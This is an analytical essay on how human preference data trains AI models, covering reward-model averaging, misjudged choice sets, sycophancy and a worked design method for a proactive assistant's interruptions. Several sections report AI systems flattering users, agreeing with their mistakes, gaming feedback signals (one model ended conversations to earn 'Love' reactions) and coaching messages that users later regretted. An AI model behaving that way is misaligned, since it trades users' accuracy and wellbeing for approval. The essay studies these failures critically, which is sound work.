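If everyone picks the style that suits them, the call-like style wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a score 0.41 higher than the alternative, and training pushes the assistant towards it. The score doesn't reflect how much each person gains or loses, because a click from someone slightly pleased counts as much as a click from someone miserable.

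The example assumes that people never pick the style that suits them less. Suppose instead that each person's picks are somewhat random and follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who would gain 1 point from the call-like style then picks it 73% of the time, and someone who would lose 3 picks it only 5% of the time. The style wins just 46% of comparisons and scores −0.17. The win rate now partly reflects how strong people's preferences are, because people with a weak preference pick the other option more often than people with a strong one. Real raters probably fall between these two cases, so the mistake is possible but not inevitable.

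Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model cannot access. Examples include the rater's income, the day of the week and the instructions the rater received. They imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on these users' choices makes the assistant mention the grant less. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but some low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

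The researchers prove that, when there is hidden context, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it doesn't account for how much good each answer does. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do. For example, a rater from a poorer family might mark down a good answer about essays if doing so helped the answer about grants.

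Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range is narrow when raters agree about an answer and wide when they disagree. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The training data did not include which of the two each rater had judged. The method still detected the conflict between the two aims. When answers with a wide range were marked down, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round an assistant's safety training.

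A wide range of scores for the call-like style would show the developer that people disagree about it, which a single score of +0.41 does not. But if raters always pick what suits them, comparing two styles can't show whether the people who are worse off with the call-like style lose 3 points or 0.3, because their clicks would be the same either way. To find out, the developer would have to ask people how much they mind the style, or see what they would give up to avoid it.

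Another approach is to stop looking for one score that suits everybody. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) examined votes on creative and everyday questions, found no single standard behind them, and therefore built reward models that users can customise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) answers the objection that a model for every user would cost too much by pointing to software that runs thousands of small personal add-ons on a single graphics chip. But cost may not be the main obstacle. With PRISM, a handful of past ratings barely improved predictions about an individual, so a developer who could afford a personal model for each user might still have little useful data to build it from.

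A setting that lets people turn off the call-like style would solve this case more easily. But the developer won't think of adding one without knowing that a sizeable minority dislikes the style.

### Options that were never available

Someone's choice is informative only relative to the options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a system is wrong about those options. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

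A developer could make the same error when studying how people use an assistant. Suppose the software starts by giving equal odds to a woman preferring typing by 2 points and preferring speaking by 2 points. If she types a message when she could have done either, the probability that she prefers typing rises to 88%, and after three such messages it is 99.8%. But if she was in a library each time and couldn't speak, her messages are no evidence of her preference, and the probability should stay at 50%. Software that wrongly assumes she could have spoken would still raise its estimate with each message she types there.

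Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with a robot that learns by watching a person cross a grid containing patches of lava. In most of their random tests, the robot's wrong assumption made no difference to the best plan, but in some it did serious damage. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had seen this route and rejected it, so it badly misjudged the person's priorities.

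Raters who compare two answers are less exposed to this problem, because their options are the two answers on the screen. But their choice provides no information about answers that neither model wrote. If both answers give a long explanation of tax law, a rater who would have liked the assistant to ask a question first can only pick the less bad one. Similarly, Lengel and Daft's managers could not have recorded a liking for text messages in 1984, because the questionnaire had no box for it. A developer can reduce the problem by including unusual answers in the comparisons, such as a two-line reply or a question back to the user, and by giving raters a box to write what they would have preferred.

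### Approval before the consequences

The students in Kumar and Epley's study chose email before they knew how a phone call would go. Users who give a thumbs-up know more, because they have read the answer they are rating. But they usually haven't acted on it yet, so they can like advice that turns out badly.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with or praising people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

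OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks, so we don't know how much of the flattery they caused.

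Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement about the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

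The testers' vague discomfort was more informative than the users' approval, much as interviews with aerospace staff revealed things a questionnaire would have missed. A complaint that doesn't fit any existing measurement may be a sign that a measurement is missing. This doesn't mean that experts are generally the better guide. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone.

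Other developers' systems have gone wrong in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training an assistant to earn more of the "Love" reactions that users can leave on a message. The most heavily trained version earned 28% more, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps it learned to say goodbye because users tend to leave "Love" reactions on warm goodbyes.

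Research on flattery gives some idea of how common the problem is. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average score.

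They also tested whether this gap predicts the effect of stronger pressure for high scores. As a simple substitute for training, they had an assistant write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more flattery on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. Pressure for high scores therefore doesn't cause flattery by itself, and can push an assistant towards the truth when truthful replies score higher.

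Flattery is hard to remove because users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that each model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The method that had reduced length bias didn't work here, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

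People may not notice the harm an AI does when they approve of its answers. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to an AI about a personal conflict. Those whose AI flattered them rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they also became less willing to repair the conflict. This may be partly because the flattering AI's answers were less likely to mention the other person. A developer who collected only the ratings would have concluded that the flattering version was the better product.

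In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead someone to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up than average.

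Those signs show a risk of harm rather than actual harm, and users who click a rating button may not be typical. Some people like to hand over decisions and don't regret it. But the researchers found about fifty cases in which people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached them through, and many said later that they regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." A user who gave a draft a thumbs-up before sending it might have given it a thumbs-down afterwards, but the training data would include only the first rating.

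### Would more data and better models solve this?

A defender of preference learning could reply that these faults come from small data sets and simple reward models. With enough comparisons from enough different people, the data will include the rare cases in which the longer response is not the more thorough one. A reward model that can reason about the user might also detect padding and flattery.

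The reply holds for some of the faults. *WorldPM* (2025) reports training reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models became steadily better at spotting answers with deceptive features as model size and training data grew. The larger models also improved on questions with definite answers. When a reward model can identify correct answers, length is less useful as a clue. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also sided with mistaken users less often than the oldest one, although one still did so 58% of the time.

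However, the WorldPM models did not improve steadily with size on matters of taste. This may be because the tests of taste relied on the opinions of a few people or AI systems, which no amount of forum data could predict. We would also expect this result if people disagree about taste, since more data can show how many people prefer each answer but can't make them agree.

More data of the same kind won't remove flattery or the averaging problem either. Shapira et al. and Siththaranjan et al. assumed unlimited comparisons in their main proofs, and the faults remained. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, a larger sample measures that tendency more precisely. Shapira et al. suspect, but haven't tested, that the tendency is stronger when users rate answers to their own questions, as with a thumbs-up button, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. If they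 are right, collecting more ratings from ordinary use could make flattery worse.

Varied data helps if features such as length vary independently of quality. The mathematics answers were useful because Fein and colleagues changed the length and kept the correctness the same. A few hundred pairs like these may be more informative about length than millions of ordinary comparisons in which long answers are also better. But researchers have to suspect that length is a problem before they can design the pairs. To test for flattery, they could give raters the same question with and without the user's opinion, or have people other than the user judge the answer.

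It is harder to judge how far AI models can stand in for people or reason about what they want. Broukhim and colleagues had three AI models rate the same answers as their human participants. When a model gave two answers very different scores, people also tended to agree about which was better, so a developer could use AI ratings to find the comparisons that need more human raters. But newer models weren't consistently better at predicting people's ratings. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash were off by an average of 18 to 20 points when predicting human ratings of text, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, which is about two years older.

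*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the variety of preferences that models of three sizes generated. The smallest model produced the most variety and the middle one the least, so larger models did not consistently give a fuller picture of what different people might want. The three models also agreed very little with each other.

These results come from older or inexpensive models, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. A stronger model may well recognise that an answer is flattering, or guess that a man who asks for a furious email to his brother will regret sending it. But some men will be glad they finally said it. To learn how often such guesses are right, a developer needs to know whether the man sent the email and what he thought of it a week later, and a thumbs-up on the draft shows neither.

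## How should a behaviour specification use both kinds of evidence?

Developers have to decide what an assistant should do when a user asks for an angry email before they can learn how all such emails turn out. They record these decisions in a behaviour specification, a written statement of how an assistant should act and why. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

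### The current specifications

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Spec changed because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform how a model understands what people want. A model may therefore use both what users say and what they have done.

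Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules about style. The model therefore has to rely more on its own inferences about the user, so their accuracy matters more.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is still a useful guide to how OpenAI treats preferences, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in philosophy and in practice. Under the 2025 version, context or a user's history can override guidelines on matters such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as honesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't drift without the user noticing. In effect, an inferred preference can change how an answer sounds, but only a stated one can change whether it is true. This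 seems right, because a user can see and correct a wrong guess about tone but may never find out that the facts were bent to please them.

In 2025, OpenAI told its models to point out briefly when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect the user's decision. It told them to assume that those goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But the length of a session doesn't show whether the time was beneficial.

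Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic says that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, though Claude won't always live up to it. The constitution distinguishes what people ask for from the goals behind the request, and accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Such an endorsement is close to a considered judgement, which is a better standard than a click but much harder to measure.

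OpenAI collects public input through feedback forms, published criticism and a project called collective alignment. In 2025 the project surveyed more than a thousand people, who ranked possible answers to contentious questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credits this process with several changes to the Model Spec in September 2025. Asking for explanations was a good idea, since a ranking alone doesn't show people's reasons. But such a survey works best for questions about what a model should say, because people can read the answers and judge them. It is less useful for deciding how an assistant should act over weeks, because most people have never used one that does.

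### When should an assistant interrupt?

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about hard cases. Interrupting people is a hard case that now arises in practice. In December 2026 OpenAI began offering its dots worldwide. Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026) describes them as "proactive personal assistants". Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Such agents can start a conversation, whereas users of earlier assistants chose when to start one.

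Suppose a woman has asked her dot to look after a weekend trip. At two o'clock on Tuesday, while she is in a meeting, the hotel cancels her room, and three rooms are left nearby. The dot could speak through her phone, send a silent alert, or leave a written note for the evening. It can't book another room with her saved card without her approval. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), its release notes, explains that the user first reviews the seller, the items and the total, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

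A developer could work out a rule for such cases in six steps.

### 1. List the attributes, including those users don't name

A developer who models a proactive assistant on a good human secretary, who knocks on the door when something is urgent, will think of urgency and politeness but may miss problems a secretary never had. A colleague may see the text on the woman's locked phone, or she may have had thirty other alerts that day. If the dot reads the message aloud, she can't go back over it, and if it waits, someone else may take the last room.

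Interviews, complaints and studies of what people respond to can all add to the list. Chen and colleagues found that, in the PRISM data, features the survey never asked about, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text features chosen to represent the survey's own attributes.

This step would have revealed the mistake of treating conversation as the ideal medium. If the list had included being able to revise a message, answer later and avoid being overheard, text could have compared well with conversation.

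### 2. Ask about concrete situations

"How proactive should your assistant be?" is a poor question, because people can agree that they want a proactive assistant and mean different things by it. General questions also lead people to rate everything as important. On PRISM's 100-point scales, helpfulness averaged 90, factual answers 89 and fluency 87, and Chen and colleagues found 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same score.

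It is better to describe the cancelled room, the meeting and the three rooms left, then ask people what the assistant should do and why. The developer can then change one detail at a time. The woman might be at home alone, there might be three hundred rooms left, or the news might instead be an email from her brother, who is hurt that she forgot his birthday. The requests for shorter answers in PRISM showed that people's concrete wishes can predict what they reward when their general priorities don't.

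People may answer carelessly if nothing depends on the answer. Ellis and Huang dealt with this by drawing one lottery decision at random and paying people according to the result. A developer could tell users that one of their answers, drawn at random, will decide how their own assistant behaves for the next week.

In the media case, concrete questions would have exposed the unsupported inference from "a call is warmer" to "people who care about each other will call". Researchers who asked people to rate media from cold to warm learned how people see the telephone, but not what they would do after a quarrel with a sister. Lengel and Daft did ask about particular messages, but all sixty came from office life.

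### 3. Offer options that separate the attributes

If the dot can only speak at once or leave a note for the evening, a user who picks the note might dislike being interrupted, dislike being overheard, or think that a hotel room can wait. Offering two more options helps to separate these reasons.

| Option | When she learns | Interrupts the meeting | Colleagues can hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak now | At once | Yes | Yes |
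| Silent alert now | At once | Yes | No |
| Silent alert when the meeting ends | Within the hour | No | No |
| Written note | In the evening | No | No |

Someone who rejects speech but accepts the silent alert probably minds being overheard. Someone who rejects both but likes the alert after the meeting minds the interruption but still cares about the news. Learning something immediately can't be fully separated from being interrupted, but a message that takes two seconds to read comes fairly close.

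Before texting existed, researchers did not have such options. A trial of written messages that arrived in seconds would have shown that people wanted the speed of a phone call without the conversation.

### 4. Assign some options at random and ask people afterwards

Even a well-separated choice shows only what people expect to like. With users' consent, and when little is at stake, the software could pick at random between a silent alert and a note. A few days later, it could ask whether the message came at a good time and whether the user would want the same again.

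Kumar and Epley's random assignment of students to phone or email is the model to follow. It showed that the medium people choose isn't necessarily the one that serves them better. Random assignment also avoids the problem in the German interviews, where people who chose voice liked it much more than those who had it chosen for them.

Records of use can't replace the questions. A user who silences a spoken message after two seconds may be annoyed, or may have heard all she needed. If she reads a note and acts on it without replying, a count of replies will wrongly record a failure. The developer should also question the people who got notes, since they are the ones who may have lost a room because nobody interrupted them. It should wait to ask until they know how things turned out. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used before the GPT-4o rollback came too early to record how the advice worked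 out.

If satisfaction on a seven-point scale typically varies by about 1.5 points from person to person, a modest sample of 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 0.3 points. Finding out which kinds of people the difference applies to takes far more participants.

### 5. Keep settings where people differ

If the trial finds no average difference between alerts and notes, users may not care, or half may strongly want alerts while the other half strongly dislike them. Media researchers risked the same confusion when they averaged anxious people, who preferred texts, with lonely people, who preferred calls. Checking how widely the answers vary would distinguish the two cases, and if users are split, a setting would let each group choose what suits them.

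OpenAI made sensible use of both kinds of evidence in January 2026, when it lowered the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 (how long the model reasons before it answers). OpenAI said it did this because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The new default followed what most people seemed to prefer, and users who wanted more thorough reasoning could still choose a longer setting.

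The episode also shows two weaknesses of settings. OpenAI accidentally reduced one of the longer settings, called Extended, at the same time, and didn't restore it until 4 February. A user who had asked for extra care got less of it for more than three weeks, and may not have noticed. The preference for speed is also less clear than it looks, because people notice a slow answer at once but may not notice until much later that an answer was wrong.

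### 6. Predict the uptake of an untried option, then check

Surveys can ask about options that don't exist yet, but the answers may not match what people do. Real choices show what people do, but only with the options already on offer. Economists combine the two in a joint model, which assumes that people give each feature of an option the same weight when they answer a survey as when they make a real choice.

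Suppose a survey of people in meetings gives a weight of +1.5 to learning the news at once, −1 to being interrupted and −1 to being overheard. A note has none of these attributes, so its value is 0.

speak now = 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5

silent alert = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5

By the same logistic formula, 38% of people should choose speech over a note, and 62% should choose a silent alert over a note.

Now suppose the assistant so far offers only speech and notes, and that in practice 27% choose speech. That share corresponds to a value of −1, twice as far from zero as in the survey. One explanation is that people answer questions about an imaginary hotel more carelessly than they make real choices. Carelessness pushes every answer towards fifty-fifty, which shrinks all the weights in the same proportion. A joint model corrects for it with a scale factor, here 2:

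value in use = 2 × value in the survey

The silent alert is then worth 1 point, and the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it to a note.

Economists estimate the weights and the scale factor together, choosing the values that make the survey answers and the real choices jointly most likely. They can add a term for a known bias, such as a wish to seem hard-working. Morikawa and colleagues used this kind of model to study rail travellers.

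The method needs some attributes that appear in both sets of data, similar people in both, and enough variety in the real choices to test whether one scale factor fits all the weights. The example lacks that variety. People may have answered the survey carefully but underestimated how much they mind being overheard, so that the true weight on being overheard is −1.5 and the other weights are right. Speech would then be worth −1, which fits the real choices just as well, but the silent alert would be worth only 0.5 and the forecast would fall back to 62%.

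Data from users who are at home alone could show whether the scale factor is right or the survey misjudged exposure, provided that an interruption bothers them as much there as in a meeting. Nobody can overhear these users, so they should prefer speech to a note 73% of the time in the first case and 62% of the time in the second.

The developer should write down the forecast before offering the silent alert to a random group of users. If only 40% choose it, something is missing from the list, such as the colleague who can read the locked screen. Similarly, a small trial of texting would have exposed the flaw in the richness-only model before anyone relied on it.

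But a joint model doesn't correct for mistaken expectations. If people expect interruptions to bother them more than they actually do, this will only show in the answers they give after the random trial.

Giving an AI model both kinds of evidence does not create a joint model either. When the two conflicted in the lottery experiment, Claude followed people's written instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did, which Ellis and Huang think is consistent with differences in how the companies train them. If so, the weight each model gave to the two kinds of evidence was a by-product of training rather than an estimate based on how reliable each kind was.

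### Overriding people's choices

Suppose the random trial shows that people who choose spoken alerts are, on average, 0.3 points more satisfied when they get notes. Should the developer switch them to notes?

The objection is that this would be paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. The woman knows better than the developer whether she can risk losing the room. The average also hides differences between people. If the benefit of notes varies between people by about a point, then around 38% of those who chose speech were right to, and switching everybody to notes would make that group worse off. The developer also chose the satisfaction question, as Kumar and Epley chose closeness, and users may care about something it doesn't measure.

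There is also reason to distrust the developer's motives, because a company that can override its users for their own good can also override them for its own benefit, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. OpenAI raises a version of this concern about itself. It writes that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

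One argument for intervening is that somebody has to choose what the assistant does before the user has said anything. A developer that follows users' choices is not neutral, because its earlier defaults and designs helped produce those choices. Following them can also serve the company's interest in engagement. A dot that speaks up often will get more replies than one that leaves notes, so a developer that counts replies as a sign of what people want will make the dot speak more.

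In March 2026 OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", in one of its models. Teasers invite another message, so a developer that took every extra message as evidence that users liked the preceding phrase would have kept them.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate mistakes about means from disagreements about ends. Someone who wants to stay on top of her travel plans and believes that notes would make her miss things is making a prediction. The developer can tell her that people who tried notes missed very little, and offer her a week's trial. That respects her goal and leaves the decision with her. The developer would find it much harder to justify overriding someone who has tried both and still likes being talked to, because it thinks quieter days are better for her.

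The remaining disagreement is about people who can't easily act on their own goals, like the guest with the crisps. If a user has told the assistant that she wants fewer distractions and then answers every alert within seconds, her statement deserves more weight than her replies. If she has stated no such goal, the developer has to guess what she wants. Assuming that everyone wants self-improvement, as the 2025 Model Spec does, makes such guesses easier to defend but no more likely to be right.

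### Settings, defaults and second thoughts

A setting lets the user decide, but many people never open a settings page, and those who do may choose before they have tried the alternatives. They may also be overconfident. Ellis and Huang found that people greatly overestimated how much better one source of information would represent them than the other. An assistant could offer the setting when it matters, by adding "Should I interrupt you for things like this?" to the note about the hotel, but asking too often would itself interrupt the user.

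Reversible defaults limit the damage from a wrong guess. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "libertarian paternalism" for steering people with defaults they remain free to change. In 2025 OpenAI told its models to prefer actions that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. Asking for approval at every step would be safer still, but OpenAI warned that people who must confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything.

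For interruptions, reversibility is a reason to start quietly. An assistant can follow a note with an alert, but it can't take back something it said aloud in front of the user's colleagues. Waiting can also be irreversible. If someone else books the last room before the user sees the note, an alert will come too late.

Asking people what they think of a default after they have lived with it for a while comes closest to a considered judgement, but it also has the clearest practical drawbacks. The answers arrive weeks after the developer needs them, and each request takes up some of the user's attention. People forget the alerts that went well, and may come to approve of whatever they are used to. Those who switched the assistant off in irritation won't be there to answer, so the developer has to find them.

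Before any trial, a reasonable draft rule might be that the dot leaves a written note unless the matter is likely to get worse before the user reads it. In that case it would send a silent alert, and it would speak only if the user has asked for speech or can't safely look at a screen. The woman in the meeting would get a silent alert if three rooms were left and a note if there were three hundred. The brother's hurt email is harder because it has no deadline, but she might be upset to learn that her assistant had known about it for six hours. Some people would want to be told at once and others would want to finish their day first, so the dot should ask her which she prefers before such a message arrives.
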